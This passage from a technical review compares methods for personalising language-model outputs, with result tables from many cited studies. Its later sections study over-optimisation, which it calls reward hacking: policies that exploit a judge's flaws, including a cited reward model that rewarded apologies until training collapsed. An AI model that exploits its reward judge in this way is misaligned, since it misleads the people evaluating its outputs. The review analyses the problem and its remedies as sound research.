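| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| The same, plus an adapter per user | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| DPO, user's text over a random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| DPO, best against worst by ROUGE | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO, full rule | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

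The full rule beat the best competing method on each task by about 11% on average. (The paper's text gives 13.1%, which does not match its table.) Most of this gain came from pairing the best output with the worst, as picked by a judge that had seen the user's text. The rule's distinctive factor added less than 1% on three tasks and 5% on headlines. The same measure served as both judge and evaluator, which favours the last two rows over the others.

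DPO with the user's own text as the chosen response did worse than supervised fine-tuning on three of the four tasks. A human text and a random model sample differ in many ways unrelated to the user, so the model can tell them apart without learning much about the user's taste. Separate adapters for each user, trained with the full rule, also did worse than the shared policy, scoring 0.391 on abstracts, 0.482 on product reviews and 0.242 on headlines. The researchers suggest that one person's data is too sparse and noisy.

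They chose DPO after comparing it with four related losses on two kinds of Amazon review. KTO learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, while ORPO and CPO don't use a reference model.

| Loss | Film and TV reviews | Music reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.355 | 0.371 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.354 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| IPO | 0.252 | 0.161 |

These are ROUGE-1 scores. On ROUGE-L, KTO barely beat DPO, so the top two are practically tied. IPO may have done poorly because its fixed target was too small, especially if the comparison used the β of 1 from the main experiments.

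### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

Fresh candidates add little if the policy keeps writing the same thing. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a bonus to the DPO objective for responses unlike those already collected. The bonus is proportional to

1 / √( N + λ ),

where N is the number of times a prompt and response have appeared and λ is a small constant. A response seen four times earns about half the bonus of one seen once.

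Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so the researchers estimate N with a small network. Each time a response appears, they label it with a fresh list of random coin flips (+1 or −1) and train the network to predict the labels from the language model's hidden state. The best prediction for a response seen m times is the average of m flips, whose mean square is 1/m. Similar responses have similar hidden states, so they share counts.

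In each of three rounds, the policy wrote one response per prompt. A small reward model ranked it alongside two responses from a public dataset, and the best and worst of the three became the pair. The reference model was the policy from the previous round. The researchers also tested pairing the best and worst of five samples, which combines DPO with best-of-N during training. These are the length-controlled win rates of Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2.0.

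| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% |
| Offline DPO, best and worst of five | 26.0% |
| Online DPO | 33.2% |
| Online DPO with best-of-five | 34.1% |
| Online DPO with the exploration bonus | 35.5% |

Going online added almost 11 points, best-of-five added one more, and the bonus added 2.4 to plain online DPO. Standard errors on this benchmark are usually above one point, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. With only a fifth of the data, the bonus added 3.6 points (31.8% against 28.2%), which is more encouraging for small datasets. Replacing the 0.4-billion-parameter reward model with one of 8 billion helped more than best-of-five or the bonus, raising the last row's figure from 35.5% to 41.8%.

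Exploration could help a user whose taste the policy rarely satisfies. However, the bonus rewards novel responses whether or not the user would like them. With another model, Zephyr, responses grew longer in the last round and the length-controlled win rate dipped. The researchers suspect that longer text counted as novel.

### Whether the data has to be fresh

In an early comparison by Guo's team, human raters preferred online to offline DPO on Reddit summaries 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, with the rest tied. This result does not isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the source of the preference labels also differed. The offline policy learned from human choices between older responses, while the online policy learned from labels generated by a large language model.

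Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 chatbot prompts and varied only how often the model that generates the candidate responses received the latest weights. In every run, they paired the candidates that the same reward model ranked best and worst. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

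| Training | GPT-4 as evaluator | GPT-4o as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| New weights every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| New weights every 5 steps | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| New weights every step | 83.1% | 62.8% |

Even the offline pairs came from the starting policy here, so they were on-policy when training began. They became stale as the policy changed, which lowered results by 23 to 30 points. Candidates a few steps old worked nearly as well as new ones, and on mathematics problems even 100 steps made no difference, so a developer can generate candidates in batches. Part of the benefit of online training may come from the larger number of responses. One pass through 1,000 prompts took only 32 steps and training ran for up to 1,500, so offline training had to reuse the same responses on every pass. Reuse would be an even bigger problem for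 a questionnaire with a few dozen prompts.

In contrast, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that a model's own responses are sometimes not the better training data. They trained each of three models for one round on either responses from a public dataset or its own responses, and used the same judge to label both. The measure is again the length-controlled win rate.

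| Model | Before | Dataset responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The differences for Phi-2 may be chance, but Zephyr's are large. After an initial round on the dataset responses, Zephyr reached 33.3% with a second round on its own responses, compared with 23.8% when the second round reused the dataset. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model must first train on varied examples of what the judge prefers, and benefits from its own samples once it can produce good ones.

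A personalised policy could resemble either Llama 3 or Zephyr. A modern chat model writes well in general, as Llama 3 does, but it may be as far from an unusual user's style as Zephyr was from good answers. Training first on the user's questionnaire choices and then on fresh pairs would cover both cases. *AIR* recommends pairing one on-policy response with one from another source, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

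GAP-DPO is the most direct test of fresh comparisons on personal writing, and it found no clear benefit. Generating and scoring new candidates after every pass through the data gave about the same results on abstracts and book reviews. However, GAP-DPO is not strictly online DPO, because all its candidates came from a frozen model. It also used thousands of prompts and a judge that could consult the user's real text.

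A learned judge's errors can cancel out the advantage of fresh data. Guo's team repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges and had another language model compare the resulting policies with offline DPO. The online policy won 82% of comparisons when trained with the largest judge, 47% with a medium one and 36% with one the same size as the policy. Human raters scored the last policy about the same as offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46. So fresh comparisons from a weak judge were no better than old ones from people, and a personal judge fitted to a few dozen choices may well be weak.

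## Which method gives better personalised outputs

Thonet and colleagues ran all four methods on the same users and test questions in two datasets. In DnD (Dungeons & Dragons), 10 fictional characters choose how to act in 129 fantasy situations, with three options each. In ELIP, which includes the question about civil engineering, eight users choose between four answers to each of 100 questions. The researchers used about half the items (64 situations and 50 questions) for training and the rest for tuning and testing. GPT-4o wrote the options and chose between them in the role of each user.

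The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, trained separately for each user. Its prompt contained only the question or situation, so anything personal in a response had to come from training or selection. GPT-4o-mini used a five-point scale to rate how well each response suited the user. It also compared each response with the untrained model's response and with the option the user had picked for the same item. The table shows gains over the untrained model, which scored about 3.1 on DnD and 2.7 on ELIP. The win rates are averages over both datasets.

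| Method | Judge | Gain on DnD | Gain on ELIP | Average gain | Win rate against untrained model | Win rate against user's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 69.0% | 41.1% |
| Offline DPO | None | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-N | Ordinary reward model | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 57.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | Ordinary reward model | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 59.0% | 35.3% |
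| Online DPO | Ordinary reward model | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 68.4% | 44.9% |
| RFT | Ordinary reward model | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 74.2% | 48.4% |
| Best-of-N | FaRM | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 64.4% | 34.6% |
| Online DPO | FaRM | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 77.8% | 56.2% |
| RFT | FaRM | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 77.1% | 53.1% |

(The PPO gains seem to cover only the test items. Including the tuning items, as for the other methods, gives about 0.31 on DnD and 0.09 on ELIP.)

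For comparison, GPT-4o gained 0.82 when it wrote the responses itself with access to the user's description. RFT with FaRM, the judge that weights 20 readable qualities, achieved about 60% of that gain without access to the description.

RFT and online DPO with FaRM gave the best results overall, but neither clearly beat the other. RFT had the higher average rating, though which one rated higher depended on the dataset, and online DPO had the higher win rates. In a repeat of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, both methods gained about 0.55. Best-of-N gained the least with either judge, and PPO gained the second least with the ordinary judge.

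The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice between RFT and online DPO. Replacing the ordinary reward model with FaRM added 0.08 to 0.11 to each method's average gain. With the ordinary reward model, RFT only matched offline DPO and online DPO did worse, so fresh comparisons gave no benefit.

### When the user's own choices are enough

Offline DPO came close to the best methods without needing a judge. It trained on every pairing of a user's pick with a rejected option, which gave 128 pairs per user on DnD and 150 on ELIP. On ELIP, its gain of 0.54 was well above the 0.42 for online DPO with FaRM and just below the 0.57 for RFT.

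Offline DPO's results on DnD are harder to interpret. Thonet and colleagues also ran a tournament between 15 approaches, using five random items per user, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Offline DPO came second on ELIP, behind GPT-4o with the user's description, but 14th on DnD, ahead of only the untrained model. Their DnD ratings imply that offline DPO would beat the untrained model in about 61% of matches, while the direct comparison gave 75%. Both figures come from the same evaluator, so the disagreement shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of opponents and test items.

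A judge may help most when the questionnaire contains no good option for the user, though the evidence here comes from only one character. Grog, a DnD character, is an impulsive half-orc barbarian who enjoys battle. The evaluator gave the options he picked an average of only 2.87, compared with 3.46 across all characters, probably because GPT-4o tends to write more diplomatic behaviour. After RFT with FaRM, his responses scored 3.30 and beat his picks 70.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the average character. FaRM could learn from his choices that he preferred direct action, then reward responses that were more direct than any of the options. Supervised fine-tuning on his picks would have taught the policy to imitate the options.

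The results also suggest that overfitting was mild. On ELIP, RFT with FaRM scored 3.33 on the training questions and 3.27 on the test questions. Training low-rank adapters worked nearly as well as training all the weights, with test scores of 3.62 versus 3.57 on DnD and 3.17 versus 3.27 on ELIP. With the ordinary reward model, adapters lowered the ELIP score more, from 3.21 to 2.95.

### Limits of the comparison

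Thonet and colleagues never ran PPO with FaRM, so their experiments provide little evidence about how PPO would perform with a good personal judge. They left it out because PPO needs more memory and, with the ordinary reward model, had done worse than RFT and online DPO. If FaRM had helped PPO as much as it helped the other methods, PPO's average gain would have been about 0.3, still well below their gains. But PPO trains on the size of the scores, and FaRM's scale varies from user to user, so the improvement could have been smaller or larger.

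The methods also used different numbers of candidates. Best-of-N drew 10 for each test question. RFT drew 10 per training prompt in each of five rounds, while online DPO drew two. Online DPO achieved similar results with a fifth as many new candidates as RFT, and it might have done better with more.

Repeated rounds help explain why RFT did so much better than best-of-N with the same judge. If the policy learned the winners perfectly, five rounds of best-of-10 would equal choosing the best of 100,000 responses. Real training falls far short of this, but it can still reach responses that a sample of 10 would very rarely include.

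The first-round candidates for RFT and online DPO also included the user's questionnaire pick. GPT-4o wrote those picks, so both methods could train a small model on text from a much stronger one, as supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO did. Best-of-N and PPO used the picks only indirectly, through the judge, and had the two lowest average gains with the ordinary reward model. The evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, comes from the same family as GPT-4o and may favour its style. PPO nearly matched online DPO on DnD, so training on GPT-4o's text can't explain all the differences between methods. The paper doesn't report a test of RFT without the users' picks, which would show how much they contributed.

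Finally, real people may be harder to satisfy than the eight ELIP users, who are combinations of three either-or preferences. A real user's taste may depend on the topic or change from day to day. The researchers suggest a study in which people fill in the questionnaire and rate the results.

### GRPO and DPO with the same personal judge

*P-GenRM* offers a closer comparison of two training algorithms because it used the same personal judge for both. The judge, also called P-GenRM, is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices and writes an evaluation before scoring the candidates. It first infers what the user is like, then turns this into weighted criteria for the current request. When one user asked for music recommendations, the judge gave helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100 and accuracy a weight of 20. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it raised accuracy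 to 25 and added a criterion for philosophical openness.

The judge learned in three stages. It first imitated evaluations that another model had written and that led to the right choice. It then trained with GRPO on the reward

R = 0.5 · (coverage of the user's stated preferences) + 1.0 · (1 if the chosen response scored higher, otherwise 0).

An evaluation that scored 0.8 for covering the preferences and ranked the responses correctly would earn a reward of 1.4. The last stage added more and more difficult pairs and dropped the first term of the reward.

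The 8-billion-parameter judge predicted 72.7% of users' choices on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for an ordinary reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Averaging 16 evaluations for the user with 8 based on similar users raised the judge's accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%. The judge needed little data from each user, though it had already learned from many other users' choices. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth did not improve it.

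The researchers used this judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the Chatbot Arena data, once with GRPO and once with DPO. Each version served all users and received the current user's past preferences in its prompt. Three language models then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the responses suited the user. The table shows averages over five evaluation runs.

| Policy | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
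|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 3.16 | 2.91 | 2.80 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 3.34 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DPO | 3.45 | 3.17 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 3.35 |

GRPO and DPO both raised the small model's score above that of a model almost nine times its size. GRPO scored only 0.04 higher than DPO, about a tenth of the gain from training. This lead is larger than the noise between evaluation runs, but those runs all graded the same two trained models, so training each again could change the order. DPO already ranked higher when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge.

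The result suggests that the choice between GRPO and DPO matters little when the judge is good. It is weaker evidence that the judge's personal information caused the gain. The paper doesn't compare these policies with one trained on an unpersonalised judge's verdicts, so some of the improvement could come from better responses in general. It is also unclear whether the DPO pairs came from the policy's own samples, so this may not be a test of online DPO. The experiment did not include best-of-N or RFT.

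### How the methods differ on general preferences

Studies of general preferences can compare more methods because they have much more data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning. They also tested best-of-16 with PPO's reward model. The training data combined general instructions with examples of safe and unsafe responses.

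No method was best on every measure. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO were the most factual, and DPO and PPO were the safest. DPO was also the best at offering constructive alternatives when it refused a harmful request, but its answers tended to be long. PPO best balanced offering alternatives with being concise. All the methods except ORPO made responses to the same prompt more alike in meaning than supervised fine-tuning did.

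A larger Llama model evaluated the responses. Three human annotators agreed with it on 81% of 1,920 judgements, but on only 63% of those about conciseness. The findings about length are therefore less certain than those about safety, where agreement was 98%.

This suggests that the best personalisation method may depend on the user. A developer who trains with offline DPO may need to check that a user who likes short answers gets them. But the longer responses also reflect the general training data, where longer answers tended to be preferred. A user's own preference pairs could train the model to write shorter ones, so we can't predict from the study which method would suit a particular person.

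The safety results are more directly useful because they compare selection and training using the same reward model. The table shows how often each method answered a harmful request at a temperature of 1. Only the first of the three datasets resembles the training data.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
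| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

On the familiar dataset, the starting model refused four in five requests, and best-of-16 came close to PPO. On DataAdvisor, the starting model refused fewer than one in ten, and best-of-16 answered 73.9% of harmful requests, compared with 2.0% for PPO. Selection works well when the starting model often produces responses the judge scores highly, but training has a much larger advantage when such responses are rare.

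A shortage of good candidates was probably not the only problem. If every DataAdvisor prompt had the same 91.3% chance of a harmful answer, all 16 candidates would be harmful only 23% of the time, and a perfect reward model could have chosen a harmless one the other 77% of the time. But the model may refuse some requests often and others never, which would make samples with no refusal more common. The results don't show how much of the failure came from the candidates and how much from the reward model.

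### Why best-of-N wins in one study and loses in another

Best-of-N was the weakest of the four methods in the FaST experiments. Yet Zhang and He found that on three of five writing tasks, best-of-N with only 5 to 10 candidates beat policies fine-tuned separately for each user. The two studies' set-ups differ in almost every way.

| | Thonet and colleagues | Zhang and He |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's prompt | The question or situation only | Also includes examples of the user's writing |
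| Candidates | 10, at a temperature of 1.2 | Up to 30, at 1.5 or 1.7 |
| Judge's data from each user | 50 to 64 choices | Up to several thousand scored samples |
| Trained policies in the comparison | Supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, PPO, online DPO, RFT | Supervised fine-tuning with adapters |
| Evaluator | A language model rating the fit to a simulated user | Word overlap with a real user's text |

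The studies contradict each other less directly than they first appear to, because Zhang and He compared best-of-N with policies that imitate a user's past writing, not with PPO, RFT or online DPO. The FaST results still need an explanation, because in those experiments best-of-N also lost to simple supervised fine-tuning, with average gains of 0.14 and 0.22 against 0.34 for fine-tuning.

The choice of judge is the best-supported explanation, because researchers have changed the judge while keeping the candidates the same. In Zhang and He, the pooled judge did worse than random choice on headlines and the probabilistic one did much better. Shrinking the adapter of an ordinary per-user judge did not help. Its scores on headlines stayed between 0.136 and 0.139 at every size tested, compared with 0.179 for the probabilistic judge. Ma and colleagues found a similar contrast between general reward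 models and a small ranker trained on the task. The prompt included the user's profile in both cases, so providing that information isn't enough if the judge can't identify a good response.

The amount of data may explain why the judge was better in one study than in the other. In Zhang and He, a tenth of each user's headline data was too little for the best judge, but even that was as many as 240 scored samples, more than a questionnaire provides. FaRM needs less data, and it improved best-of-N. In direct comparisons on the test items, responses selected by FaRM beat those selected by the ordinary reward model 58.5% of the time on DnD and 54.5% on ELIP.

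However, the judge can't be the whole reason for Best-of-N's smaller gain. RFT gained 0.51 with FaRM, so FaRM's scores contained enough information to improve the policy substantially. Best-of-N gained only 0.22 with the same scores, probably in part because few of its ten candidates suited the user.

A policy with no information about the user can produce a suitable style only by chance. Thonet and colleagues also tried putting all the user's training choices in the prompt and asking the model to describe the user before answering. This gained 0.33 without training or selection, more than best-of-N gained with either judge. They did not try best-of-N with that prompt, which would test this explanation most directly.

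Zhang and He first prompted the policy with only a description of the user's style, then added examples of the user's writing. The table shows word-overlap scores, with perfect selection choosing from 30 candidates.

| Task | Description only, random choice | Description only, perfect selection | Description and examples, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.112 | 0.218 | 0.376 |
| Titles | 0.381 | 0.477 | 0.584 |
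| Abstracts | 0.243 | 0.271 | 0.406 |
| Reddit posts | 0.189 | 0.226 | 0.245 |
| Product reviews | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.259 |

On every task, a random response written with the examples scored higher than the best of 30 written without them. Selection also helped more when the responses were written with the examples. On product reviews, selecting with the probabilistic judge raised the score by 0.078 with the examples and by 0.029 without them.

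The size of these differences calls for some caution. With examples but no description, random headlines scored between 0.13 and 0.19 across the paper's tests. Adding a description raised this to 0.376, which is surprising because the description alone scored only 0.112. The experiment supports the idea that a better prompt helps, but the headline scores are not a reliable measure of how much.

Evidence on whether a longer user history improves outputs is mixed. With the same ranker, Ma and colleagues found that the best-of-64 score for tweets rose from 0.410 for users with fewer than 10 past items to 0.446 for those with 50 to 99. For headlines, the score fell from 0.195 to 0.139 when users had 100 or more. Each of these prompts included only three retrieved items, so a longer history mainly gave the system more examples to choose from.

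Differences in how varied the candidates were could help explain the disagreement. The number of candidates cannot, since best-of-N overtook the fine-tuned policies in Zhang and He with no more than the ten used in the other study. The best evidence on variety comes from Janiak and colleagues, who ran best-of-16 at two temperatures. On DataAdvisor, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 reduced harmful answers from 88.1% to 73.9%. Raising it made almost no difference without selection, so the improvement came from giving the reward model more varied candidates. No one has run the same test with a personal judge and a language-model evaluator.

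If the evaluator in the FaST experiments had graded all ten candidates, the results would also show how good the best one was. It would then be possible to distinguish the judge's mistakes from a lack of suitable responses.

Word overlap may have favoured best-of-N in Zhang and He, because they trained their judges to predict the same overlap scores they used for testing. They trained the fine-tuned policies to reproduce the user's text one token at a time. As a check, they also measured similarity in meaning for the selected headlines. The probabilistic judge still did best, at 0.392 compared with 0.372 for random choice, but the ordinary per-user judge, which had beaten random choice on word overlap, fell below it at 0.362. They did not report this check for the fine-tuned policies, so the claim that selection beats fine-tuning rests on word overlap alone. A language model's ratings in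 the same study had almost no correlation with word overlap.

The fine-tuned policies in Zhang and He may also have been weak because they used adapters. The FaST results make this less likely, since adapters worked nearly as well as full training when the judge was good, although that test used RFT. A more plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning only imitates a user's past texts, while best-of-N also benefits from thousands of scores on the policy's own attempts. RFT or online DPO could use those scores too, but neither study tested them with so much data per user.

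A developer can combine selection and training. Zhang and He also used their judge to select among headlines from the fine-tuned policies. A single sample from these policies was already much better than one from the untrained model, and selection improved the results further, though by less than it had for the untrained model. One reason is that the fine-tuned policies' headlines varied less in quality. Another is that the judge had learned from the untrained model's headlines, so it was scoring a kind of text it had not seen in training.

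## What happens when the judge is pushed too hard

A response can get a high score because the user would like it or because the judge overrates it. The harder a method searches for high scores, the more overrated responses it finds. *Over-optimisation* is the point at which the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or declines. Many papers call this reward hacking.

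Suppose 1% of the policy's responses about civil engineering are a long apology for not knowing the user better. The user likes this apology as little as the formal answer D, so its true value is −0.5, but a flaw in the judge gives it a score of 3.0. The original four answers share the remaining 99% equally, and the judge scores them all correctly. The table shows what best-of-N would return.

| Candidates | Chance of the apology | Judge's average score | True average value |
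|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 1.71 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 2.14 | 1.62 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 2.47 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 2.92 | −0.31 |

The true value peaks at eight or nine candidates. With 256, the user would be better off without a judge. Real judges can have this flaw. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

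### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the decline requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled, and optimised a policy against each one by best-of-N or PPO.

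With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N, and
- d · (a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, which depend on the judge's size and training data. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

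By this formula, the best-of-N gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the gain peaked at 54 candidates, it would take about 440,000 candidates to bring it back to zero. The gain in the apology example falls much faster because all of the judge's error is in one response that is fairly easy to find.

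PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by the judge's score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak.

They distinguish several causes, of which two matter most here. The first is random error. If a judge's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, only half of any increase is real, so true quality lags behind the judge's score but never falls. The second is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the judge learned from. A judge trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers expect the second cause to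 explain most of the actual decline.

The gold model also simplifies the problem, because it has no gap between what people choose and what they really want.

### The same decline without a reward model

Offline DPO has no separate judge to exploit, but it can also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a different loss, at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

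For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. Gao's formula for PPO fitted the win rates well. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO and larger models were less prone to this decline. Penalising length did not remove it, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

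A policy trained directly on a user's questionnaire could likewise learn accidental features of the chosen responses. This may not show up in the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the summaries were.

### How much a small dataset can support

In experiments by Gao's team, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. Repeating the same data four times did not help. This threshold is not universal, since the ordinary reward models in FaST did far better than chance with just 50 questions per user, though those simulated users had simple tastes and the starting model was newer.

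Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimise with a given number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the gain in true score is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where σ is the spread of true scores, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger p means that comparisons carry over better from one prompt to another. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, but it can still exploit the judge's errors.

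One experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest judge with noise-free labels, the best gain from best-of-N followed √(log M) almost exactly (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well (0.990), while growth in proportion to M fitted poorly (0.571). Extra data helps, but with quickly diminishing returns.

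For 50 comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling stops rising at a divergence of about 4.6, or 270 candidates. If p is 0.1, it stops at 2.4, or about 29 candidates. These figures are extrapolations, because 50 comparisons is far fewer than the smallest dataset that Aouad and colleagues tested. They also describe the best possible use of the data, so a real personal judge would probably peak earlier.

### Exposure of the four methods

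Best-of-N selection can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the policy. With ten candidates, a response that the policy gives once in 1,000 samples reaches the user at most 1% of the time, however much the judge overrates it. A developer who notices a problem can lower N for the next request.

PPO, RFT and online DPO have no such limit because each step builds on the result of the last, so the judge's errors accumulate. If RFT fitted the winners perfectly, three rounds of best-of-four would raise the share of responses containing the apology from 1% to 4%, then 15%, then 47%. Carrying the best response forward, as FaST does, would make this worse.

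Actual training has a much weaker effect than this. FaST ran five rounds of training, each using the best of ten responses. If the model had fit those choices perfectly, it would have produced almost nothing but apologies, yet RFT with FaRM had the highest average rating of the methods tested. A judge fitted to a few dozen choices can therefore remain useful for several rounds. FaRM may be harder to exploit because its scores depend on only 20 qualities, though the language-model evaluator could have missed some failures.

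With PPO, the risk also depends on the scale of a user's scores. At β = 1, the optimal policy in the example gives the apology 6% of the time. For a user whose scores are all three times as large, the figure is 43%.

Online DPO does not use the size of the judge's error in overrating the apology. But if the judge always picks the higher-scoring response, the apology still wins every comparison with another answer, and a larger β only slows the increase in its probability. Sampling new responses does not correct this, because the same judge assesses them.

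### KL penalties, early stopping and new judgements

A KL penalty is the standard defence, but Gao's team found that it mostly acted like early stopping. PPO runs with different penalties reached the same gold score at a given divergence, and a stronger penalty made them stop sooner. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

To stop early, the developer has to know when to stop. In these experiments, the gold model's scores showed when the policy peaked. With a real user, the developer would have to ask that user which of two versions of the policy gives better answers. With 25 such comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is ten percentage points, so the developer would detect only a large decline. It is more practical to set the same cautious limit for everyone, based on tests with other users.

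Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of PPO, with a gold model labelling responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training each judge on preferences from all rounds so far worked best.

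In the same experiments, policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and restarting from the original policy was more reliable. A developer should therefore keep the starting policy and retrain from it when the judge changes. Few users would make 1,000 new comparisons per round, so a personal version would have to work with far fewer.

### Regularised best-of-N

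Best-of-N can also include a penalty. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. It cites an earlier finding that plain best-of-N gets worse beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the preference labels are wrong.

The KL version picks the candidate with the highest value of

r(y) + β · log π_ref(y).

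This follows from the usual KL penalty, because a policy that always returns y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the reference model. With β = 0.5, the apology's score falls from 3.0 to 0.7 and answer A's from 2.0 to 1.3, so A wins. Another version penalises candidates that differ in meaning from the rest of the sample, and a third uses length. The length version is the simplest and did at least as well as the others in tests on two general preference datasets.

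Ichihara and colleagues explain why the penalty helps by analysing a version that samples from the regularised optimum instead of always picking the top candidate. Maximising the penalised score is equivalent to optimising for the worst case within a set of possible errors by the judge. With β = 1, this set includes overestimates of up to about 4.6 points for a response with probability 0.01, but only about 1.4 points for one with probability 0.25, so the method guards most strongly against inflated scores for unlikely responses.

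The penalty makes it harder to personalise responses for users with unusual tastes. They may want exactly the responses that the policy rarely gives, and these are penalised just as the apology is. Tuning β for each user could help, but it would again require evidence about what the user really likes.

Researchers also disagree about whether plain best-of-N needs improving. Earlier theoretical work by Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, trace the disagreement to what each analysis measures:

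| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error | Squared difference from the true score | Share of pairs ranked wrongly |
| Success | Average true score | Win rate |
| Plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N | Suboptimal, except for right-or-wrong rewards | Optimal |
| Very large N | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

Sriraman and Block also propose a regularised version whose guaranteed performance does not decline as N grows. Their measure of error suits personal judges because a questionnaire shows only which responses a user prefers. But a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a terrible one equally, so the average true score may be a better measure for a user who strongly dislikes certain responses.

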